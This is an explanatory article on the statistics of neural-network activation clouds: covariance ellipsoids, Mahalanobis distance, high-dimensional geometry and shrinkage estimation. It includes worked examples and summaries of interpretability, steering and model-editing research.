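# Activation clouds and their ellipsoids: describing the spread and orientation of a neural network's hidden activations

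## What an activation cloud is and why it is not a point

An activation cloud is the set of vectors that one layer of a neural network produces over many inputs. Each vector is a long list of numbers that the network computes while turning an input, such as a sentence, into an output. Researchers who want to understand a trained network, or to change its behaviour, often begin by collecting these vectors and treating each one as a point in space. They usually summarise the cloud by its average, which is a single point. But the cloud also has a size, a shape and an orientation. The simplest description of these is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with as many dimensions as each vector has numbers. Researchers use such ellipsoids to judge how unusual an activation is, to filter activations, and to change a model's output while it runs.

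### Layers, tokens and activation vectors

A neural network is a series of numerical steps grouped into layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and outputs a new list. The list that one layer produces for one input is an activation vector. Two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper, and three locate a point in a room. An activation vector can contain thousands of numbers, but it also locates a point, and we can calculate distances and angles in the same way.

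Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, Postmus's bachelor's thesis from the University of Groningen, describes this process in GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. The model first looks up a vector for each token in a table. Each layer then adds to that vector in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens' vectors, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. The running total is called the residual stream. Postmus, following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), describes it as the network's "communication channel" because whatever one layer adds is available to every later layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vectors into predictions of the next token.

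A prompt of ten tokens therefore yields ten vectors at each of GPT-J's 28 layers. A thousand such prompts yield 10,000 vectors at any one layer, and those points in 4,096-dimensional space are an activation cloud.

### Mean, covariance and eigenvectors

The tools for describing a cloud are easiest to follow in two dimensions. Suppose a layer produced only two numbers, and four inputs gave the vectors (7, 9), (1, 3), (5, 5) and (3, 7). The mean is the average of each number in turn, here (4, 6). Subtracting the mean from each vector gives the deviations (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

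Variance is the average squared deviation. For the first number it is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 5, and the second number has the same variance. Covariance measures whether two numbers move together. It is calculated by multiplying the two deviations of each vector and averaging the products, which gives (9 + 9 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 4. A positive covariance means that when one number is above its average, the other tends to be as well. The covariance matrix is a table of these variances and covariances.

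| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 5 | 4 |
| Second number | 4 | 5 |

A matrix usually turns the direction it multiplies. This one, for instance, sends (1, 0) to (5, 4). An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. Here (1, 1) becomes (9, 9), so it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 9, and (1, −1) is unchanged, so it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. For a covariance matrix, the eigenvalue is also the variance of the cloud along that direction. The four points therefore have a variance of 9 along the rising diagonal and 1 perpendicular to it, which gives standard deviations of 3 and 1. These two directions are the cloud's principal axes. The eigenvalues add up to 10, as do the two variances on the diagonal of the table. This sum, called the total variance, measures the size of the cloud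 without regard to direction.

Only the scale changes in a real model. The covariance matrix of a GPT-J layer's activations has 4,096 rows and columns and about 8.4 million distinct entries, and its ellipsoid has 4,096 principal axes.

### Why a fixed network produces a spread

An activation cloud is spread out because the inputs differ. Once training ends, the weights are fixed, and the same input gives the same vector every time, with one small practical exception. Willison (2025), reporting on work from Thinking Machines Lab, explains that hosted models often give varying results for the same prompt because the number of requests the server processes together keeps changing. This variation comes from numerical rounding.

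Inputs differ in the token itself, its position in the text, the words before it, the topic and the style. The token "bank", for example, enters GPT-J with the same starting vector in a sentence about rivers and in a sentence about loans. Attention then adds information from the words before it, which differ between the two sentences, so after a few layers the two copies of "bank" sit at different points. Over a large body of text, even a single token therefore produces a cloud.

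The cloud would shrink to a point if every input were the same, and something close to this happens at one position in many language models. These models start every text with the same marker, the beginning-of-sequence token, and let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Because nothing comes before the marker, its vector is identical for every text at every layer. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOS Summary* that this vector carries no information about the input, even though later tokens give it a disproportionate share of their attention. Zhu and colleagues let the marker attend to the whole prompt at a single layer, so its vector varied with the prompt and formed a cloud. Across four models that handle images and text, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points over ordinary step-by-step prompting.

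A cloud would also shrink to a point if a layer discarded every difference between its inputs. In a related effect called rank collapse, the token vectors in a text move towards a shared subspace, or in the extreme towards their average, as the network gets deeper. According to *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026), attention alone causes this at a doubly exponential rate, and something similar happens in graph neural networks that repeatedly average each node with its neighbours. Full collapse is mostly a theoretical limit, however. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) notes that it only really occurs in linear systems, and argues that heavy attention to the first token helps to keep the other vectors apart.

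*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different final vectors at their last token, both in a freshly initialised model and after any finite number of training steps. The exceptions are contrived, such as a model in which two tokens have exactly the same starting vector, or involve operations that the proof excludes, such as rounding to a small set of values. The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same vector. The theorem rules out only exact coincidence, so two vectors can still lie so close together that the difference hardly affects the shape of the cloud.

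### A cloud depends on what goes into it

A layer has a separate cloud for each set of inputs run through it and each choice of which tokens to keep.

Token position alone makes a large difference. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments on 262,144 sentences from the Pile, a large text collection. The researchers took vectors from every layer of Llama 3.2-1B at the 1st, 2nd, 4th and so on up to the 1,024th token, and estimated the entropy of each set, a measure of its variety. At a given layer, entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. Deeper layers had higher entropy at the same position and levelled off later. Clouds from the fifth and five-hundredth tokens of the same texts are therefore not interchangeable.

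Representing a whole sentence or answer as one point requires reducing its token vectors to a single vector, a step called pooling. Two common methods are keeping only the last token's vector and averaging all of them. *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses two clouds from the same model. One contains the vectors of all the tokens in a single answer. The other contains one average vector per answer, across many prompts. The two clouds can have quite different shapes because the first captures variation within an answer and the second captures variation between answers.

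Pooling also affects which properties of the text show up. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, compared pairs of sentences in DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. Their similarity score compares the neighbourhoods in two sets of vectors, one for the original sentences and one for their matched partners. If two originals are nearest neighbours, the score depends on how close their partners are in the second set, and vice versa. It is 0 when the two sets are arranged independently and 1 when the nearest neighbours in both sets coincide. For sentences with the same grammatical pattern but different meanings, joining the last six token vectors end to end gave a score above 0.7 at every layer. Averaging the vectors lowered the score at every layer, although it remained above 0.4. Paraphrases instead scored higher after averaging, plausibly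 because the average removes word order, which paraphrases change. Vectors from the last token alone gave similar patterns with a weaker signal.

In practice, "the cloud of a concept" means the activations on a set of texts that express the concept, since the concept's region can't be read directly from the model. For example, Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, built a cloud for the task of producing antonyms. They wrote prompts that list pairs such as hot and cold and end with a word whose opposite is missing, then stored the vector of the final token at one layer. The resulting cloud reflects the layout of the prompts and the choice of words as well as the antonym task, so a different set of prompts for the same task would give a somewhat different cloud.

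### Spread within groups and between them

If a collection mixes several kinds of input, part of its spread comes from differences between the kinds and part from variation inside each kind. The law of total covariance separates the two exactly: the total covariance equals the average covariance within the groups plus the covariance of the group means. In symbols,

C = Σₖ pₖCₖ + Σₖ pₖ(mₖ − m)(mₖ − m)ᵀ

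where pₖ is the share of inputs in group k, Cₖ and mₖ are that group's covariance matrix and mean, and m is the mean of everything.

Suppose a layer produces two numbers for each sentence, and we run four positive and four negative sentences through it. The positive sentences give (7, 8), (7, 2), (5, 8) and (5, 2), with mean (6, 5) and variances of 1 in the first number and 9 in the second. The negative sentences give (3, 6), (3, 4), (1, 6) and (1, 4), with mean (2, 5) and variances of 1 and 1. The overall mean is (4, 5), so each group mean differs from it by 2 in the first number and equals it in the second.

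| | Variance of first number | Variance of second number | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average within groups | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Spread of group means | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Sentiment accounts for 4 of the 10 units of total variance. Yet the combined covariance matrix shows the same variance in every direction and does not reveal that the cloud consists of two separate groups. This is because the long vertical spread of the positive sentences balances the horizontal gap between the groups.

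Changing only the proportions of positive and negative sentences can undo that cancellation. With nine positive sentences for every negative one, the spread of the group means falls from 4 to 0.9 × 0.1 × 4² = 1.44, and the average within-group variance of the second number rises to 8.2. The total variances become 2.44 and 8.2, so the cloud now has a clear long axis at right angles to the difference in sentiment.

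The law also applies to average pooling. If each text is a group, averaging over its tokens keeps the spread of the text means and discards the spread within each text.

### What the spread in trained models consists of

Real text rarely comes with sentiment labels, but every activation vector has two labels for free: the text it came from and its position in that text. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, used these to write each vector as a sum of four parts:

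h = μ + pos + ctx + resid

Here μ is the mean of all vectors at the layer. The positional part, pos, is the average over all texts at one position, minus μ. The context part, ctx, is the average over all positions in one text, minus μ. The remainder is resid. Because every text has a vector at every position, the cross terms cancel, and the covariance matrices of pos, ctx and resid add up to that of the whole cloud.

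Song and Zhong applied this to 6,400 samples per model. The positional vectors had a simple structure, often tracing a smooth spiral within about 8 to 13 dimensions. Their size relative to the whole centred cloud was 0.84 in GPT-2 on web text, 0.78 in BERT, 0.30 in BLOOM and 0.14 in Llama 2. These figures compare the greatest extent of the positional part with that of the cloud, so 0.84 does not mean that position makes up 84% of the variance. The gap between models probably has to do with design, since GPT-2 and BERT add a position vector to each token at the start, whereas BLOOM and Llama 2 handle position inside the attention step.

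The context part clusters by document and topic. In GPT-2 on web text, context vectors from the same cluster had an average cosine similarity of 0.44, against 0.10 for different clusters (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Position and context also occupied nearly perpendicular directions in GPT-2, though less so in Llama 2. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) later split activations similarly, into a mean, a positional offset and a "semantic" vector for everything else, to study how much text a model can handle at once. Neither split reveals much about the remainder. Song and Zhong describe it as not negligible and note that it contains information specific to individual tokens.

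A more recent measurement suggests that simple groupings leave most of the cloud's variance unexplained. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, ran Wikipedia text through 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, took vectors from the second-to-last layer, and grouped them by the token that came next in the text. Those tokens were then sorted into ten broad categories. Differences between categories accounted for 4–12% of the total variance, and differences between tokens within a category for another 4–13%. The remaining 79–91% lay among vectors with the same next token. GPT-2 XL was an outlier at 69%. The proportions changed little between models of 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, or when the number of distinct tokens rose from about 500 to 26,000.

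Abrahao interprets the large share as stored information about context rather than noise that better training would remove, and the stability of the figures fits that reading. But the 79–91% covers everything that the next token does not determine, including the preceding words, the topic, and the positional part that Song and Zhong separated out.

The result depends on the inputs and how they are grouped. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) used inputs that each belong to a known task, and measured how much variance remained after accounting for the task and the current token. The remainder shrank as the context grew and was smaller in later layers, until task and token explained most of the variance. This does not contradict Abrahao's result, because inputs that differ mainly in their task and current token vary less in other ways than pages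 of Wikipedia do.

There is also a limit to how well any sum of separate parts can describe a deep layer. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) splits word vectors into a part for the individual item, a part for its class, and an interaction that neither part supplies alone. The interaction was at most 0.0088 before the first layer and grew with depth to between 0.0455 and 0.2449, depending on the model and the category. The researchers first divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, because a few coordinates with very large values would otherwise dominate the result. The measured make-up of a cloud therefore depends partly on how one scales its axes.

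### What an average leaves out

Many methods reduce a cloud to its mean, which discards its orientation. For instance, Postmus and Abreu's baseline adds the average of the stored vectors for a task to a model's activations. The cloud in the first example, with points (7, 9), (1, 3), (5, 5) and (3, 7), has the same mean, (4, 6), as a second cloud with points (7, 3), (1, 9), (5, 7) and (3, 5). Each coordinate also has a variance of 5 in both clouds. But the covariance is 4 in the first and −4 in the second, so the long axis of the first cloud rises from left to right and that of the second falls.

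Suppose a new input gives the vector (6, 8), which lies about 2.8 units from the shared mean along the rising diagonal. That diagonal is the long axis of the first cloud, with a standard deviation of 3, so the vector is ordinary there. In the second cloud it is the short axis, with a standard deviation of 1, so the vector lies nearly three standard deviations out. We can't see this difference from the mean or the variance of each coordinate, because both are the same for the two clouds. Postmus and Abreu object that point representations discard this information about correlations.

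How much an average captures in a real model depends on what it averages over. Acevedo and colleagues computed one average for each grammatical pattern, over sentences that share it, and one for each meaning, over translations of a sentence into six languages. In the central layers of DeepSeek-V3, the two together accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of a sentence's vector. The sentences were at most ten words long. The researchers think some of the rest is probably grammar and meaning that simple averages miss.

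## From a cloud to an ellipsoid

The covariance matrix of a cloud defines an ellipsoid: a surface around the mean that reaches far out where the activations vary a lot and stays close in where they vary little. With μ for the mean and Σ for the covariance matrix, the ellipsoid consists of all points x that satisfy

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) = c²

Here x − μ is the deviation of x from the mean, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ, the matrix that undoes multiplication by Σ. The raised ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a single number. The constant c sets the ellipsoid's size, and doubling c doubles its width in every direction.

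The equation is easier to read in coordinates along the principal axes. Let zᵢ be the distance from the mean to x along the i-th axis, and let λᵢ be the eigenvalue of that axis. Multiplying by Σ stretches this axis by λᵢ, so multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides by λᵢ, and the equation becomes

z₁²/λ₁ + z₂²/λ₂ + … = c²

The surface crosses the first axis where every other z is zero, which gives z₁ = ±c√λ₁. The half-length of each axis is therefore c times the square root of its eigenvalue, or c standard deviations. For example, when c = 1, the ellipse for the four-point cloud with eigenvalues 9 and 1 has half-lengths 3 and 1.

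### Mahalanobis distance

Exactly one of these ellipsoids passes through any given point, and its value of c is the point's Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the cloud:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Mahalanobis distance is measured in standard deviations of the cloud, which differ by direction. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced it in 1936, after work on comparing skulls by their measurements.

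Take a cloud centred on zero with this covariance matrix:

| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 5 | 3 |
| Second number | 3 | 5 |

Multiplying (1, 1) by the matrix gives (8, 8), and multiplying (1, −1) gives (2, −2), so the eigenvalues are 8 and 2. The standard deviations along the two diagonals are √8 ≈ 2.83 and √2 ≈ 1.41. The points (3, 3) and (3, −3) are both at an ordinary distance of √18 ≈ 4.24 from the centre. But (3, 3) lies on the long axis, at a Mahalanobis distance of 4.24 / 2.83 = 1.5, and (3, −3) lies on the short axis, at 4.24 / 1.41 = 3.

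If each coordinate were divided by its own standard deviation, both points would be at the same distance, √(9/5 + 9/5) ≈ 1.9, because both coordinates have a variance of 5. Their Mahalanobis distances, 1.5 and 3, differ only because of the covariance of 3. Dividing each zᵢ by √λᵢ turns the ellipsoid into a sphere and Mahalanobis distance into ordinary distance. This change of coordinates is called whitening. Researchers use Mahalanobis distance to flag unusual inputs and to tell kinds of activation apart.

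### An ellipsoid for any cloud, contours only for some

Any cloud with finite variances has a covariance matrix Σ, and therefore an ellipsoid, whatever the cloud's shape. (If the cloud has no variance in some direction, the ellipsoid is flat in that direction and Σ has no inverse.) Saying that a cloud has an ellipsoid claims little about it, because Σ contains only averages of products. A much stronger claim is that the ellipsoids are contours of equal density, so that vectors are equally common everywhere on one surface and rarer on each surface further out.

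The stronger claim holds for a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. Its density is proportional to exp(−d²/2), where d is the Mahalanobis distance from the centre, so points at the same distance have the same density. The claim also holds for other elliptical distributions, such as the multivariate t, whose density falls off more slowly far from the centre.

The claim can fail for a simple cloud. Each point is made by drawing a number x from a standard bell curve and tossing a coin, with heads giving (x, x) and tails giving (x, −x). Both coordinates follow a bell curve with variance 1. Their covariance is zero because the contributions from heads and tails cancel, so the covariance ellipse with c = 1 is a circle. But every point lies on one of two crossing lines. The points (1, 1) and (1.41, 0) have the same Mahalanobis distance, but only (1, 1) can occur.

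*The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared activations from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with a fitted Gaussian. The raw values fitted badly. After the researchers subtracted the mean, the values of individual coordinates came much closer to a bell curve. This was enough for their argument, but it does not establish that the ellipsoids of the whole cloud are density contours, because the coin-toss cloud would pass the same test.

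Whatever the cloud's shape, the average of zᵢ²/λᵢ over it is 1 for every axis, so the average squared Mahalanobis distance equals the number of dimensions. The share of the cloud beyond distance c is therefore at most the number of dimensions divided by c². In two dimensions, at most 22% of any cloud can lie beyond a distance of 3, compared with about 1.1% of a Gaussian cloud. Treating an activation as improbable because of its Mahalanobis distance usually relies on a figure closer to the Gaussian one than to the general bound.

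### Spread around the mean and spread around zero

Many methods skip the step of subtracting the mean. They average the products of the raw coordinates, which gives the second-moment matrix R. (The literature on conceptors, which are filters computed from clouds, calls R the correlation matrix, a name that statisticians use for something else.) The two matrices have a simple relationship. Write each vector as x = μ + e, where e is its deviation from the mean, and expand the product xxᵀ. The terms that mix μ and e average to zero because the deviations do, and the result is

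R = Σ + μμᵀ

The extra term μμᵀ adds the squared length of the mean to the spread in the mean's direction and adds nothing in directions perpendicular to it. If the mean is long enough, its direction becomes the longest axis of R, even when the cloud varies little along it.

If we move the cloud in the Mahalanobis example, which has eigenvalues 8 and 2, so that its mean is (6, −6), its covariance matrix stays the same and its long axis still runs along (1, 1). The mean points along the short axis and has squared length 72, so the eigenvalue of R in that direction is 2 + 72 = 74. The eigenvalue along (1, 1) stays at 8, so the longest axis of R now lies along the cloud's narrowest direction.

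Cao and colleagues found something similar when they trained Qwen3-0.6B. They computed the leading direction of its uncentred activations, which is the longest axis of R. Late in training, the cosine similarity between this axis and the mean approached 0.99 for the inputs to the feed-forward network in the deepest layer. Nearly every token vector had a positive component along the mean, whereas components along the second axis had mixed signs. The longest axis of R therefore mostly reflects what these activations have in common, rather than how they differ. The mean also grew in relative size during training, most clearly in early and middle layers.

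Subtracting the mean avoids that mistake. It also helps linear probes, which are small models trained to predict some property from activation vectors. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), transformer activations have a large common mean. If the probe's target values also have a large average, its constant term may not reach that average in a limited number of training steps. The probe's weights then align with the mean of the activations to make up the difference, and most of the weight vector encodes a constant. Centring the inputs prevents this.

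The model still depends on the mean, though. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) distinguishes subtracting the mean in an analysis, which leaves the computation unchanged, from removing it while the model runs. Removing it at a single site in Phi-2, another small language model, shifted the next-token predictions by a KL divergence of 0.27 to 1.43, depending on the site. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and zero means no change. Removing the mean at every measured layer from the sixth onwards raised the divergence to 4.38. The paper's explanation is that the mean keeps many feed-forward units "off".

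The leading axes of Σ can also miss much of a useful mean direction. *HeadEdit* (2026) describes a method for adjusting a model's behaviour within a small set of directions. On a test of when models should call an external tool, the first eight centred axes captured 79.6% of the squared length of the mean direction in Gemma, 62.1% in Qwen and 43.0% in Llama. Including the mean direction in the set, while keeping the total at eight directions, improved Llama's decisions about when to use a tool. The researchers tried this variant only on Llama and do not claim that every model needs it.

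Σ is the right matrix for measuring distances within a cloud and describing the shape of its variation. R is better when a method acts on whole activation vectors, as model editing does. Model editing alters a weight matrix to change a fact stored in a model, while trying to leave the outputs for other inputs unchanged. If the edit changes the weights by Δ, the output for an input vector k changes by Δk. The layer multiplies the whole of k, including the cloud's mean, so the total unwanted change over many inputs depends on their uncentred matrix.

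A third option is to subtract the mean m of some other set of texts. The matrix is then Σ + (μ − m)(μ − m)ᵀ, which includes the gap between the two means as if it were spread. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) subtract the mean of the activations they use to compute the covariance, and note that other work has subtracted the mean of a broader sample of text. The two choices can give different longest axes for the same cloud.

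### Why a high-dimensional cloud is hollow

A drawing of an ellipse full of dots, packed most densely in the middle, is a fair picture of a Gaussian cloud in two or three dimensions. It is badly wrong in hundreds of dimensions, because hardly any points lie near the centre.

The squared distance from the mean is the sum of zᵢ² over all axes. In a Gaussian cloud the zᵢ are independent, and each zᵢ² has mean λᵢ and variance 2λᵢ². The squared distance therefore has mean tr Σ and variance 2 tr Σ². The trace tr Σ is the total variance, and tr Σ² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues.

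With 1,000 dimensions of variance 1, the squared distance from the centre has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of √2,000 ≈ 45. The distance is therefore about √1,000 ≈ 31.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Almost every point lies in a thin shell between 29.5 and 33.7 from the centre.

The density of a Gaussian is highest at its centre, but few points lie near it because volume falls much faster towards the centre than density rises. In 1,000 dimensions, shrinking a ball to 90% of its radius multiplies its volume by 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, which leaves about one part in 10⁴⁶.

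Because the activations lie mostly in a shell around the mean, the mean is not a typical activation. Replacing an activation with the mean moves it to a region where the model's activations almost never fall. Two vectors drawn at random from the 1,000-dimensional cloud are about 45 units apart and nearly perpendicular when measured from the centre.

Ordinary distance concentrates like this only if many axes have comparable variance. Suppose the same cloud had one further axis with a variance of 1,000. The squared distance would then have a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of about 1,400, because that one coordinate would contribute half of the total on average. The points would form a shape more like a long hollow tube than a shell. The variances of real activation clouds are often very uneven across axes, so their ordinary distances can vary much more than you would expect from their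 thousands of dimensions.

Mahalanobis distance removes the unevenness by rescaling every axis to a variance of 1. For any Gaussian cloud in 4,096 dimensions, the number in GPT-J's residual stream, Mahalanobis distances from the centre cluster around √4,096 = 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A vector at a distance of 3 would be extraordinarily close to the centre, so the one-dimensional rule of thumb that three standard deviations is far out does not apply here.

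The thin shell depends on the cloud being Gaussian. If each vector's deviation from the mean is multiplied by its own random factor, say between one half and two, the density contours are still ellipsoids, but the Mahalanobis distances now vary as much as the factor does, and the shell becomes thick. A histogram of these distances is therefore a quick test of whether a Gaussian describes the cloud, provided the covariance matrix is accurate.

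### Too few samples

Estimating a covariance matrix accurately takes a lot of data. Two hundred activation vectors from GPT-J contain about 820,000 numbers, about a tenth of the 8.4 million entries to estimate.

With too few samples, the estimated ellipsoid is missing axes. Two hundred deviations from their own mean always add up to zero, so any one of them follows from the other 199, and together they span at most 199 directions. The estimated covariance matrix therefore has at most 199 non-zero eigenvalues. In the remaining directions, of which there are at least 3,897, the measured variance is exactly zero, even though the true variance may not be. Such a matrix is called rank-deficient, and it has no inverse because inverting it would mean dividing by its zero eigenvalues.

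Samples this small are common. Razdan and Balamurugan fitted each covariance matrix to 100 vectors in models with between 1,536 and 4,096 dimensions, and report that the matrices are rank-deficient. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) account for this limit by setting the number of eigenvalues to the number of dimensions or the number of vectors, whichever is smaller.

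One workaround is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros as zeros. It always gives an answer, but it ignores directions in which the sample has no variance. An input that differs from the sample mean only in those directions therefore gets a Mahalanobis distance of zero. This is the opposite error to inverting the zeros, which would make the distance infinite.

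Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured the effect of having too few samples. They trained RoBERTa, a language model with 768 numbers per vector, to recognise the purpose of a user's request from five examples of each purpose. They then used Mahalanobis distance to pick out requests that fitted none of the known purposes. They scored this by AUC, the percentage chance that a random unfamiliar request lies further out than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50. The AUC was 85.0 when they estimated the covariance matrix from 60 vectors and 98.9 when they used about 30,000, although the model was still trained on only five examples per purpose. The activations already separated the two kinds of request well, and the first score was lower because the ellipsoid was poorly estimated.

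But most of that improvement came within the first 400 vectors, when the 768-dimensional matrix was still rank-deficient, so the missing inverse can't be the whole explanation. The first few hundred vectors probably captured the directions that mattered most for this task, and later vectors added less important directions.

In theory, a matrix computed from as many vectors as dimensions can be inverted, but in a real model that many vectors are not always enough. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies editing methods that invert a second-moment matrix of feed-forward activations. One widely used method, MEMIT, computes this matrix from about 44 million vectors per layer, which takes 36 hours for GPT-J on a single GPU. GPT-J's vectors have 16,384 numbers each, so the matrix needs at least about 16,384 independent vectors to have an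 inverse. With the minimum number of vectors, the edits worked less well, and in Llama 2 7B the matrix sometimes still had no inverse. Gupta and colleagues suggest that many of the vectors were strongly correlated. Neighbouring tokens from one article share much of their context, so 1,000 of them can carry much less information than 1,000 tokens from separate articles.

For GPT-J, using about 32,000 vectors, twice the minimum, gave nearly the same results as using 44 million. Llama 2 needed ten times the minimum for reliable results, and the researchers recommend that amount in general. They judged the matrices by how well the edits worked, which is a looser standard than whether the ellipsoid is accurate.

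### How sampling distorts the eigenvalues

An estimated covariance matrix can be invertible and still give an ellipsoid of the wrong shape. Suppose the true cloud is a sphere, with a variance of 1 in every direction, and we estimate its covariance matrix from a finite sample. Every eigenvalue should be 1, but by chance the sample varies a little more in some directions than in others. With thousands of directions, these chance differences combine to make some of the ellipsoid's axes too long and others too short.

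The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the extent of the distortion. When the number of dimensions d and the number of samples n are both large, the non-zero eigenvalues fill the range from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². The table applies the law to 4,096 dimensions.

| Samples | Samples per dimension | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | 12.4 | 30.5 |
| 8,192 | 2 | 0.09 | 2.9 |
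| 40,960 | 10 | 0.47 | 1.7 |
| 409,600 | 100 | 0.81 | 1.2 |

Even with twice as many samples as dimensions, the ellipsoid estimated from a spherical cloud has about 34 times as much variance along its longest axis as along its shortest. With 200 samples, the estimate puts all the variance of 4,096 directions into 199, and the variance along each of those is at least 12 times too large. In every row, the total variance is right on average, but its division among the axes is wrong.

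The same error affects measures of a cloud's effective number of dimensions. One of them, the participation ratio, is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It is 4,096 for the true sphere but about 190 when estimated from 200 samples, and that estimate depends almost entirely on the sample size. Comparisons between models can still be reliable if every model is measured the same way. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the number of texts from 10 to 1,000 and found that the ranking of eight models by participation ratio was stable, but they advise comparing absolute values only under a fixed protocol.

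The error is larger in Mahalanobis distance than in the eigenvalues, because the distance divides by them. A direction whose eigenvalue is estimated at 0.09 instead of 1 contributes about 11 times as much to the squared distance as it should. For a Gaussian cloud with twice as many samples as dimensions, the squared distances of new vectors are on average about twice as large as they should be. The vectors used to build the matrix do not show this error, because their average squared distance always equals the number of dimensions. Ordinary new inputs would therefore look unusual compared with the original sample. We can check for this by leaving some vectors out of the matrix and comparing their average squared distance with the number of dimensions.

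### Shrinkage and the ridge term

If sampling makes the long axes too long and the short axes too short, an obvious remedy is to pull them all towards the average. Shrinkage does this by mixing the estimated matrix S with a sphere of the same total variance:

Σ̂ = (1 − α)S + α (tr S / d) I

Here I is the identity matrix, tr S / d is the average eigenvalue, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The principal axes keep their directions, and each eigenvalue moves a fraction α of the way to the average. Zero eigenvalues become positive, so the matrix has an inverse.

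In the two-dimensional example, the eigenvalues 8 and 2 have an average of 5. With α = 0.5 they become 6.5 and 3.5, which makes the ellipse rounder. The Mahalanobis distance of (3, 3) rises from 1.5 to about 1.7, and that of (3, −3) falls from 3 to about 2.3.

Shrinkage makes the matrix worse if it was already accurate. As *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) explains, shrinkage accepts a systematic error, or bias, towards a sphere in exchange for less random error from the sample. Choosing α is difficult, but Ledoit and Wolf published a formula in 2004 that estimates, from the data alone, the α with the smallest expected squared error between Σ̂ and the true matrix. The Oracle Approximating Shrinkage estimator, which Razdan and Balamurugan use for part of their analysis, has the same aim but a different formula. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) applies shrinkage to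 language-model activations because its score for how well two groups separate involves the inverse covariance matrix. Without shrinkage, a direction with almost no measured variance could make that score enormous.

A ridge term is simpler still. It adds the same small amount to every eigenvalue, replacing S with S + εI. The two remedies look different but produce the same family of shapes, because the shrinkage formula is equal to

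(1 − α) [S + εI], with ε = α (tr S / d) / (1 − α)

The factor in front changes only the size of the ellipsoid, so a ridge and shrinkage of matching strength rank inputs identically by their distance from one cloud. In practice, they differ in how the researcher picks the strength. The aperture of a conceptor also acts as a ridge term.

Talur and colleagues compared several estimators on the same task, again with five examples per purpose. The unrepaired version uses the pseudoinverse when the covariance matrix has no inverse. The diagonal version keeps the variance of each coordinate and sets every covariance to zero. The shrinkage version uses α = 0.1. The energy score, included for comparison, uses only the classifier's outputs, with no covariance matrix. All figures are AUCs averaged over 20 runs.

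| Dataset | Vectors for the covariance | Unrepaired | Diagonal | Shrinkage | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, three broad purposes | 15 | 71.4 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 93.4 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.1 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 93.9 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 95.0 |

Shrinkage helped most on the datasets with the fewest vectors. The gain was more than 23 points with 15 vectors and half a point with 750, although the datasets also differ in other ways. Ledoit and Wolf's formula gave almost the same results as the fixed α, so the exact shrinkage strength mattered little.

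The diagonal matrix scored surprisingly well, within about half a point of shrinkage on every dataset. A diagonal matrix leaves out how coordinates vary together, so its ellipsoid can only point along the coordinate axes. Nearly all of the benefit in these tests therefore came from avoiding zero and near-zero eigenvalues, not from knowing the cloud's true orientation. With ten examples per purpose, CLINC150 supplied 1,500 vectors for 768 dimensions. In that test the unrepaired matrix scored 96.1 and the diagonal one 95.7, a first small sign that orientation helped.

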